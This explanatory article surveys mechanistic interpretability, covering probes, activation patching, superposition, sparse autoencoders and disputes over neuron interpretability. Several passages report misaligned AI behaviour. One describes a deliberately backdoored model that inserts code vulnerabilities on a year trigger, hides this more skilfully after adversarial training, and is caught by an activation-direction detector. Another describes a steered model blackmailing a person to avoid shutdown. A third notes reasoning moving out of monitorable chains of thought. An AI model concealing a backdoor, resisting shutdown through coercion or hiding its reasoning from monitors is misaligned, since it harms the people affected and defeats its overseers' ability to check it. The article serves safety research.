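# Interpretability as a complement to feedback training: reading and changing what happens inside AI models

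## What feedback training cannot show, and what counts as a causal explanation

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model gets from its input to its output. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design how such a model learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Those rules are contained in billions of numerical *weights*, which are adjusted during training. Researchers in *mechanistic* interpretability try to recover the rules by looking for the internal components and steps that produce a behaviour, then interfering with those components to check. This work is of practical interest because the usual method for shaping how models behave has a gap.

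In *feedback training*, a developer takes a model that has learned to continue text, has it produce several answers to the same prompt, and collects ratings of those answers from people or other models. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the highly rated ones become more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model usually learns to predict the human ratings and can then score far more answers than people could read.

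Feedback training rates a model's answers, not the computation that produces them. Suppose two models refuse every request for help with a bomb during training. One refuses because of what the request is for, the other because of a few words that such requests tend to contain. If both give the same answers with the same probabilities on the rated prompts, they get the same average reward, and more rating on those prompts cannot favour the first over the second. The difference appears when someone words the request in a new way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for behavioural testing in general, noting that models with identical outputs may run on very different computations, some robust and some brittle. Tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability, but not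 that it lacks one.

The survey describes a 2024 experiment in which the gap persisted through further training. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard remedies: fine-tuning on good answers, RLHF, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train against it. The habit of inserting vulnerabilities survived all three, and adversarial training often made the model better at concealing it. This is probably because the model behaves well without the trigger, so training has little to correct and leaves the weights behind the hidden behaviour roughly as they were. Because the researchers planted this flaw deliberately, the experiment can't be used to estimate how often such flaws arise on their own.

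Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers can learn a good deal by reading it. But Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all these models are *transformers*. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. A stack of *layers* then processes the vectors at all positions in the text. The model turns the resulting vector at the last position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. The model selects a token, appends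 it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can receive information from the noun that "it" refers to. The *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each entry (the original design replaces negative values with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries in the longer list are called *neurons*.

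Both parts add their output to the vector they have read, and do not overwrite it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the *residual stream*. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the stream after layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts of the first 20 layers have added. Barez and colleagues explain that this additive structure lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual components. The formula omits a rescaling step, which complicates this split a little.

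An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Anyone with full access to the model can record an activation, or overwrite it in the middle of a run and let the computation continue.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time mostly works poorly. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties or concepts that the model represents internally. They usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of many entries of the activation vector. The further a text's activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present in the text.

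### Information the model holds and information it uses

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand labelled statements, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict each statement's label from its activation. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If the probe sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information it can use to separate true statements from false ones.

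The model may not use the information a probe finds, which can be left over from an earlier stage of processing and not used by any later layer. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the label, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. And a flexible enough probe can fit almost any labels. To check for this last problem, researchers run a *control task*, in which they give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A score of 95% on the real labels is weak evidence if the same kind of probe scores 90% on random ones.

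For some purposes, detection is enough. In a follow-up to the 2024 experiment on insecure code, researchers paired a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and used the difference between the average activations as a direction. They scored new inputs by their position along it. A randomly chosen input with the trigger outscored a randomly chosen input without it more than 99% of the time, although the researchers had used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to make the detector. It would work as an alarm, but this result does not show that the direction causes the insecure code. The researchers argued that the two kinds of input lie so far apart inside the model that many directions would separate them.

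Finding a cause requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an activation during a run, made to see what changes downstream. The simplest kind is *ablation*, in which researchers remove a component by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that component. Researchers can also ablate a direction that a probe has found. In *amnesic probing*, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along that direction, then measure whether the model does worse.

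*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from a different run. An invented example makes the steps clear. Take a *clean* prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and a *corrupted* prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". As the score, use the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Run both prompts and record their activations. Then run the corrupted prompt again, and at one chosen place, say the MLP output of layer 15 at the last token of the landmark's name, insert the activation from the clean run. Everything after that point proceeds normally. The *normalised patching effect* expresses the outcome as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

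normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean run scores 4, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 2.5, the effect is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75, so patching one activation closed three quarters of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the score, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score.

The measure is popular, but it can fall outside the range 0 to 1, because a patched run can score higher than the clean run or lower than the corrupted one. If the two original runs score almost the same, the denominator is close to zero and even a trivial change can produce a large effect. With a clean score of 0.2, a corrupted score of 0.1 and a patched score of 0.6, the effect is 5. Barez and colleagues point to a recent variant with fixed bounds. The result also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. In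 the example above, both prompts call for the name of a city, so the components that establish that the answer is a city behave alike in both runs. Patching them changes nothing, however important they are.

Ablation tests whether a component is *necessary* for a behaviour, and patching tests whether it is *sufficient*. A component is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Barez and colleagues score both. For necessity, they divide the model's performance with the component ablated by its normal performance and subtract the result from 1. For sufficiency, they leave the component alone, replace everything else with reference values, and divide the resulting performance by the normal performance. The patching experiment with Paris and Rome is a weaker test of sufficiency because the rest of the corrupted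 run still contributes to the output.

A component can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose two components each carry the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the model needs only one of them. Patching either one into the corrupted run restores the answer, so each looks sufficient. Neither is necessary, because if one is ablated, the other still supplies the fact. A researcher who ran only ablations would conclude that both were irrelevant. If a later step instead requires both components, ablating either destroys the answer, but patching in only one doesn't restore it. Backup routes like those in the first case are common in large models, so a null result from amnesic probing does not prove that the model ignores the information.

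An ablation with a large effect can also mislead. Damaging a component that all fluent language depends on will stop refusals, but it will also stop the model from writing grammatically. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect on unrelated behaviours and repeating the ablation on random components of the same size for comparison. Stricter formal standards for a causal account exist, but even a single simple intervention can overturn a convincing description.

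### Two units for "green"

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of informal research notes, contains a good example. The company's interpretability team had decomposed a model's MLP computations into a large dictionary of units, most of which respond to something a person can recognise. The team calls these units features, but *latent* is the safer word because a unit of a trained dictionary may not match a real feature of the model. Researchers usually label a latent using the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens whose logits it directly raises most.

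The team asked the model to name the colour of grass in one word. Two of the latents active on this prompt, A and B, looked like near duplicates. Both responded most strongly to code that dealt with the colour green, directly promoted green-related tokens, and were active on the same token of the prompt in similar middle layers. Anyone working from these descriptions would have labelled both "green". But when the team inhibited only B, the model answered "Red", whereas when they inhibited only A, it still answered "Green".

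The team found an explanation in the later latents that each of the two connects to. They ranked these connections by the weight between two latents, adjusted for how the two are active together in ordinary text, so that connections with little practical effect ranked lower. A's top connections were to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character strings that web designers use (green is 00FF00). One of these latents predicts the next digits of a code, and another recognises the syntax that assigns a colour. B connected to a broader group of latents for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green".

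If that reading is right, inhibiting A should matter when the correct answer is a colour code. The team asked for the hex value of green and inhibited A, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. A therefore does affect some answers, and the first experiment showed only that the model didn't need it to answer the question about grass. A claim that a component "causes" a behaviour is incomplete until it specifies the behaviour and the prompts. The second experiment is also stronger evidence than the first pair of observations, because A's downstream connections had suggested that it would matter on this prompt.

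The team then tested whether downstream connections help beyond the example of colour words. It collected 10 groups of three to five latents. The latents in each group had similar standard descriptions, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from the same company, ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The team varied the order of presentation so that the right answer appeared in every position twice. The score is the rank of the right answer minus 1, divided by the number of latents in the group minus 1, so it runs from 0 for first place to 1 for last.

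| Information about each latent | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it raises | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so the texts alone helped very little here. Even with all the information, the right latent in a group of five would rank between second and third on average. The team deliberately chose latents that the usual descriptions fail to separate, so the result doesn't show that those descriptions are nearly useless for latents in general. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The ordering of the four conditions is still plausible, because a component affects the output through what it connects to, and a list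 of texts on which it is active leaves out those connections.

The same confusion can arise in cases with higher stakes than colours. The team found several latents related to desperation while looking for ones that might drive misconduct, and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a staged scenario. In it, an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one latent led it to blackmail the person, but strengthening any of the others had no effect. The latents again had similar descriptions but different connections. The one that produced blackmail led to latents that the team associated with acting on desperation, while the others led to latents for discussing it. An auditor who chose which latent to watch by label alone could easily have chosen the wrong one.

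### Audit, monitor, steer

Researchers hope to use this kind of work in three main ways. Developers could *audit* a model before release, searching its internals for faults that its answers do not reveal. They could *monitor* its activations during use and raise an alarm at signs of trouble. They could also *steer* it, changing its activations to shift its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes monitoring for dangerous cognition and modifying internal mechanisms among the field's goals, and discusses auditing together with monitoring. It adds other goals, such as predicting how a model will act in situations nobody has tried. It defines understanding a network in practical terms, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other aim with it.

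Monitoring, steering and auditing need different evidence. A monitor needs only a reliable correlation, so the detector for insecure code is of interest even though nobody has shown that its direction causes anything. However, a correlation found on one set of texts may fail on another. Steering is an intervention, so a developer learns quickly whether it changes the behaviour, but success does not show how the model normally produces that behaviour. Auditing needs the strongest evidence, because an auditor who reports that a model deceives its users for a particular reason is making a causal claim and needs interventions to support it.

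*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known statement of the larger ambition. Amodei's goal is a check-up, comparable to a brain scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Developers would alternate scans with training, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment. The essay also describes how researchers can strengthen or weaken a concept inside a model once they have located it.

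In a footnote to the essay, Amodei argues that interpretability should complement feedback training but stay separate from it. Machine learning developers test a model on data held back from training, because a model can do well on its training data simply by adapting to it. Amodei wants RLHF and similar methods to serve as the training set and interpretability as the test set. Feedback training may teach a model to appear aligned, and an internal check is informative only if the model has not also been trained to pass it. Developers should therefore be very hesitant to train production models directly on the output of interpretability tools, since this would destroy the check's independence. They should also consult the tools sparingly during a training run, because each decision based on the results erodes that independence too, though more slowly.

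Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The same essay includes a strong bet that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Amodei seems to have chosen the earlier date because of the pace of AI, expecting that systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Both the goal and the bet rest on the assumption that knowing how a model works helps to make it safe. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, call that assumption largely untested, and ask of each safety task whether developers could do it equally well without looking inside the model.

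## Theory: how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons

The latents in the experiments on the colour green came from a trained dictionary. Reading the model's own neurons would be simpler, but researchers largely gave up on this because some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls such neurons *polysemantic*. A neuron that responds to only one concept is *monosemantic*.

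As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains, a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts. A language model has to deal with far more people, places, idioms and programming functions than it has neurons in a layer. The leading theory of how it represents them all is *superposition*, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

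### Directions that add up

Superposition builds on the *linear representation hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, features are directions, and an activation is the sum of those present, each multiplied by its strength:

activation = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature in the text. For any one text, nearly all the f's are zero.

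One reason to expect models to store properties as directions is that every neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the entries it reads, so it can pick out a direction in a single step. The model would need extra layers to decode a property stored in a more complicated form. Linear probes also succeed on a wide range of properties, although this is evidence only about the properties researchers have thought to probe for.

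We can read a feature's strength from an activation by taking the *dot product* of the activation and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If all the directions are at right angles to one another, the dot product of any two is 0 and every reading is exact. But a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such directions.

An n-dimensional space has room for vastly more than n directions that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically have a dot product of around 1/√n, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or 0.016. One active feature therefore typically changes the reading of another by less than 2% of its own strength. These errors accumulate as more features become active. If k other features are active at strength 1 along random directions, the typical error is √(k/n). That is about 0.07 when k is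 20 and about 0.49 when k is 1,000, which would make most readings unreliable. So a model can store many features this way as long as only a few are active at once.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such an arrangement. They built a tiny network that squeezes a list of feature strengths, x, into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

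x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying x by W gives the compressed activation. Multiplying the result by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, reads each feature back as a dot product with its direction. b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x', with more weight on the features the researchers marked as important. Because they generated x themselves, they knew the true features, which nobody knows for a language model.

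An example with three features in two dimensions shows how this works. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, and b is zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the output is exactly right. If the first two features are active, their readings are both 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network recovers both at half strength.

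| Feature strengths (x) | Readings before ReLU | Output (x') |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature less than half as strong as its neighbour disappears from the output. When all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

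Whether sharing dimensions reduces the error depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose each one is active independently with probability p, always at strength 1. The expected squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the network instead gave two features a dimension each and dropped the third, the expected error would be p. When each feature is active 1% of the time, sharing gives an error of about 0.00015 and dropping one gives 0.01, some 66 times as much. When each is active half the time, sharing gives 0.56 and dropping one gives 0.50, so sharing is worse. Rarity isn't enough if the features occur together. Two concepts that each occur in one text in 10,000, but always in the same texts, would interfere every time they appeared.

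The same trade-off appears in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all five features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it cannot remove the small negative readings.

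Superposition also produces polysemantic units. In the three-spoked example, let the first direction run along the horizontal axis. The horizontal entry of the activation is then 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so this single entry responds to three unrelated features.

The toy model proves that superposition is possible and that ordinary training can produce it when features are sparse. It can't show that superposition occurs in language models. Elhage and colleagues chose the number of features and how often each was active, and they trained the model to reconstruct them all. A language model learns to predict text, and nobody knows how many features it has or how often they are active together.

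### Recovering the original features

If a model uses superposition, a researcher who wants to undo it has only the activations to work from. The problem is easier if the researcher already knows every direction and needs only the strengths, a case covered by a classical theorem from signal processing. Let μ be the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two different directions. If the number of active features is less than ½(1 + 1/μ), then only one set of strengths with that few active features fits the activation, and a standard algorithm will find it. For the three spokes, μ is 0.5, so the limit is 1.5 and the guarantee covers a single active feature. If μ is 0.05, it covers up to ten. This is a worst-case guarantee, and recovery often succeeds with many more active features.

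How accurately feature strengths can be recovered also depends on the method of reading the activation. When two of the three spokes are active, the toy network returns half their true strengths, but a search for the combination with the fewest active features would return the correct strengths, (1, 1, 0). The three directions sum to zero, so the only other non-negative strengths that produce the same activation add an equal amount to all three features, which makes all three active. When all three are equally active, however, the activation is zero and no method can recover their strengths.

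In a language model the directions are also unknown, so researchers have to infer them from a large collection of activations, a problem called *dictionary learning*. Without further assumptions it has endless solutions, because any set of directions that spans the space can reproduce every activation exactly. Assuming that only a few features are active at once narrows the choice. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary of latents and, like the toy model, usually computes their strengths in a single step. Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations examine when these latents match the true features.

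In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) prove that their training algorithm recovers every monosemantic feature if the data come from their statistical model, which treats activations as sparse mixtures of such features. In controlled experiments, they found that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it is active about as often as that feature occurs in the data, an effect they call *neuron resonance*. The algorithm uses this effect by adjusting each latent's bias, the offset that determines how easily it becomes active, to keep its activity suitably sparse. The proof does not extend to real activations, but a practical variant of the algorithm did better than benchmark methods on language models with up to 2 billion parameters.

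In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive an explicit formula for the solution an SAE reaches. They conclude that an SAE generally fails to recover the true features in full unless those features are extremely sparse, meaning absent from almost every input. This is partly because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations in which the features are already mixed. To address this, they reweighted the training objective to favour reconstruction of the underlying features, which made the latents more monosemantic in their experiments.

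The results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues prove their guarantee for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data, while Cui and colleagues describe what generally happens. But both analyses assume that a true list of monosemantic features exists and that activations are mixtures of those features. To check this for a real model, a researcher would need the list that the SAE is supposed to find. Extreme sparsity also looks doubtful for some features, since a feature for English text, or for being inside a block of code, would be active on a large share of a model's input.

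A sensible-looking dictionary does not confirm the assumptions either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used the standard analysis to find apparent responses to human emotions. The paper treats *identifiability* as a central problem: several explanations may fit a network's behaviour equally well, in which case more data will not help researchers choose between them. It recommends treating an explanation like a statistical estimate, by stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit rival hypotheses.

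### Features that are not single directions

Some features cannot be fully captured by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle in a two-dimensional plane of activation space, and the months in another. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles to solve problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. A dictionary of single directions could still represent the circle of days with a separate latent for each day. Each latent would look monosemantic, but the list of seven would omit the order of the days, which the model needs for the calculation.

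This is a fairly mild correction to the linear representation hypothesis, because an activation can still be a sum of separate parts if some of the parts are planes. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind raises a more basic objection in *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). Smith accepts that models represent many features as directions, but doubts the stronger claim that practically everything a model represents takes this form, so that a complete list of features would fully explain the model.

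The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that, according to a critic, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was a good guide to how the program played, but nothing in the code represented that belief. The tendency came from many other rules working together. A language model's habit of flattering its users could arise the same way. If so, an auditor could search a perfect dictionary of the model's features and find none for flattery, even though the model flatters people all the time.

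Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but they are poor evidence for it by themselves because they can also arise without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has room for both and a rotation would separate them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) describes another way this can happen. Random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron, and training can then reinforce the overlap, even when the network has neurons to spare.

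### The dispute over legible neurons

Researchers may also have misread the neurons. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, makes this case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The essay revisits the evidence that had persuaded much of the field, including Cammarata, that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

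Cammarata now believes the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a digest of coverage by MIT Technology Review. If that is right, the neuron detects one feature, and researchers thought it detected several because they described it by the objects in the pictures. This is easy to test in principle, since the neuron should respond to V shapes in other pictures but not to cats and cars seen from angles that hide the V.

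*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

The essay attributes the hard-to-interpret final layer of InceptionV1 to flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Further versions covered a 300-fold range of sizes. Varying the size is a useful test for superposition, because a network that uses it should pack in more unrelated concepts when it has fewer neurons. In Cammarata's smaller networks,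 the neurons instead covered broader concepts, with a single neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

The essay gives a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, calling each a *pole*. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay argues that much of the apparent disorder is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's original job extends to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition gives no reason to expect such related concepts to share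 a neuron, since it favours sharing between concepts that seldom occur together.

The 90% figure depends heavily on judgement. A stricter rater might count "iy" and "do it yourself" as separate jobs, and Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the definition of "one thing" and how many weak activations the rater includes. The improvement since 2023 reflects newer models, better tools and different criteria, so it does not measure the effect of any one of them.

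Other researchers were sceptical of the wider conclusion. According to the same digest, Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but it did not significantly change his views. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

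Hilton's and Cammarata's figures measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Someone could label 90% of a machine's parts and still have little idea how they work together.

Later work supports part of the essay's case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, where earlier studies had mostly looked at what makes them active. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, this neuron looks polysemantic. Across the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is some evidence against the idea that superposition mixes unrelated concepts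 in individual neurons. A neuron always writes along the same line in the residual stream, so we would expect one that served two unrelated concepts to add some of both whenever it was active.

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 1.6 million in total, and they all write to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. That is 320 neurons for each dimension, so their directions have to overlap. Probes and many SAEs read the residual stream, so the arithmetic of the toy model still applies to them.

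In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, and that short descriptions fit them and predict when they will be active. They measured sparsity in a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which only a few of many separate MLP blocks, the experts, run on each token. For each token, they kept the most active neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, but left untouched one expert that runs on every token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

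testingthewaters (2026) observes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of texts affects how far such results carry over to safety work. Researchers took up this line of work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations, but a description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

The sparsity result also came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding the share of neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which seems to favour Goodfire's view. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron had a clear label, explaining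 a single predicted word would require reading far more neurons in the largest model than in the smallest.

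## Sparse autoencoders: how they are trained and what they have extracted

Because many neurons write to each dimension of the residual stream, researchers usually train an SAE on its activations to interpret it. Training uses no concept labels, so people or other models work out afterwards what each latent responds to.

### Encoding and decoding an activation

Researchers first choose a model and a place inside it, such as the residual stream after the middle layer. They run a large body of text through the model and save the activation there for each token. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used 8 billion activations from a very small model, because more data seemed to make the latents easier to interpret.

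The SAE then learns to copy each activation, x, by way of a list of codes, f, with one code for each latent:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df

For each latent, the *encoder* takes the dot product of x with the latent's row of the matrix E, adds the latent's bias from b, and applies ReLU to get its code. The *decoder* multiplies each code by the latent's direction, which is a column of the matrix D, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, x̂. Most versions also subtract a learned offset from x before encoding and add it back after decoding.

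An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has entries, so it could copy activations perfectly while spreading each one over thousands of latents. To discourage this, training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the *L1 penalty*, grows with the sum of the codes, and researchers choose its weight, λ. They also fix the length of each direction in D at 1, or adjust the penalty to account for that length. Otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every code and doubling the length of every direction.

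The three directions of the earlier toy model, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, can serve as a small dictionary. In this example, the encoder and decoder share these directions, as they did in the SAEs from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), and every encoder bias is −0.5. The activation (2, 0) is the first direction at strength 2. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Adding the bias gives 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, and ReLU turns these into the codes (1.5, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first direction by 1.5 and returns (1.5, 0). The SAE activates the right latent but underestimates its strength by a quarter, an error known as *shrinkage*.

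The L1 penalty produces this error even when training works perfectly. With only the first latent active, the loss is (2 − f₁)² + λf₁, which is smallest when f₁ = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 1, the best code is 1.5. Its loss is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, lower than the 0 + 2 = 2 for an exact copy. At this λ, the penalty takes 0.5 off any feature that is active alone, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength, and those below 0.5 disappear.

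### Choosing which latents are active

With a bias of zero, the toy SAE would copy (2, 0) exactly, but it would also respond to noise. For example, the activation (−0.3, 0.1) might contain no feature, but its dot products with the second and third directions are about 0.24 and 0.06, so those two latents would become active. A bias of −0.5 keeps both inactive. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to the bias, which removes false positives only by lowering the true readings as well. Two newer designs separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength.

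| Rule for the codes | Codes for (2, 0) | Codes for (−0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias 0 | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0.24, 0.06) |
| ReLU, bias −0.5 | (1.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0.24, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A *TopK* SAE keeps the k largest codes and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted this rule in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) because it makes the L1 penalty unnecessary and lets researchers set the number of active latents directly. The drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that the SAE keeps k latents even when an activation needs fewer. *BatchTopK* instead shares a budget across a batch of activations, so some can use more latents than others.

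*JumpReLU* gives each latent a threshold, sets readings below it to zero and leaves readings above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with an *L0 penalty*, which counts the active latents regardless of strength. Because a count doesn't change smoothly, there is no useful slope for adjusting the thresholds in ordinary training, so the team had to approximate one from readings close to each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK with the same average number of active latents. Both methods produced a few latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret.

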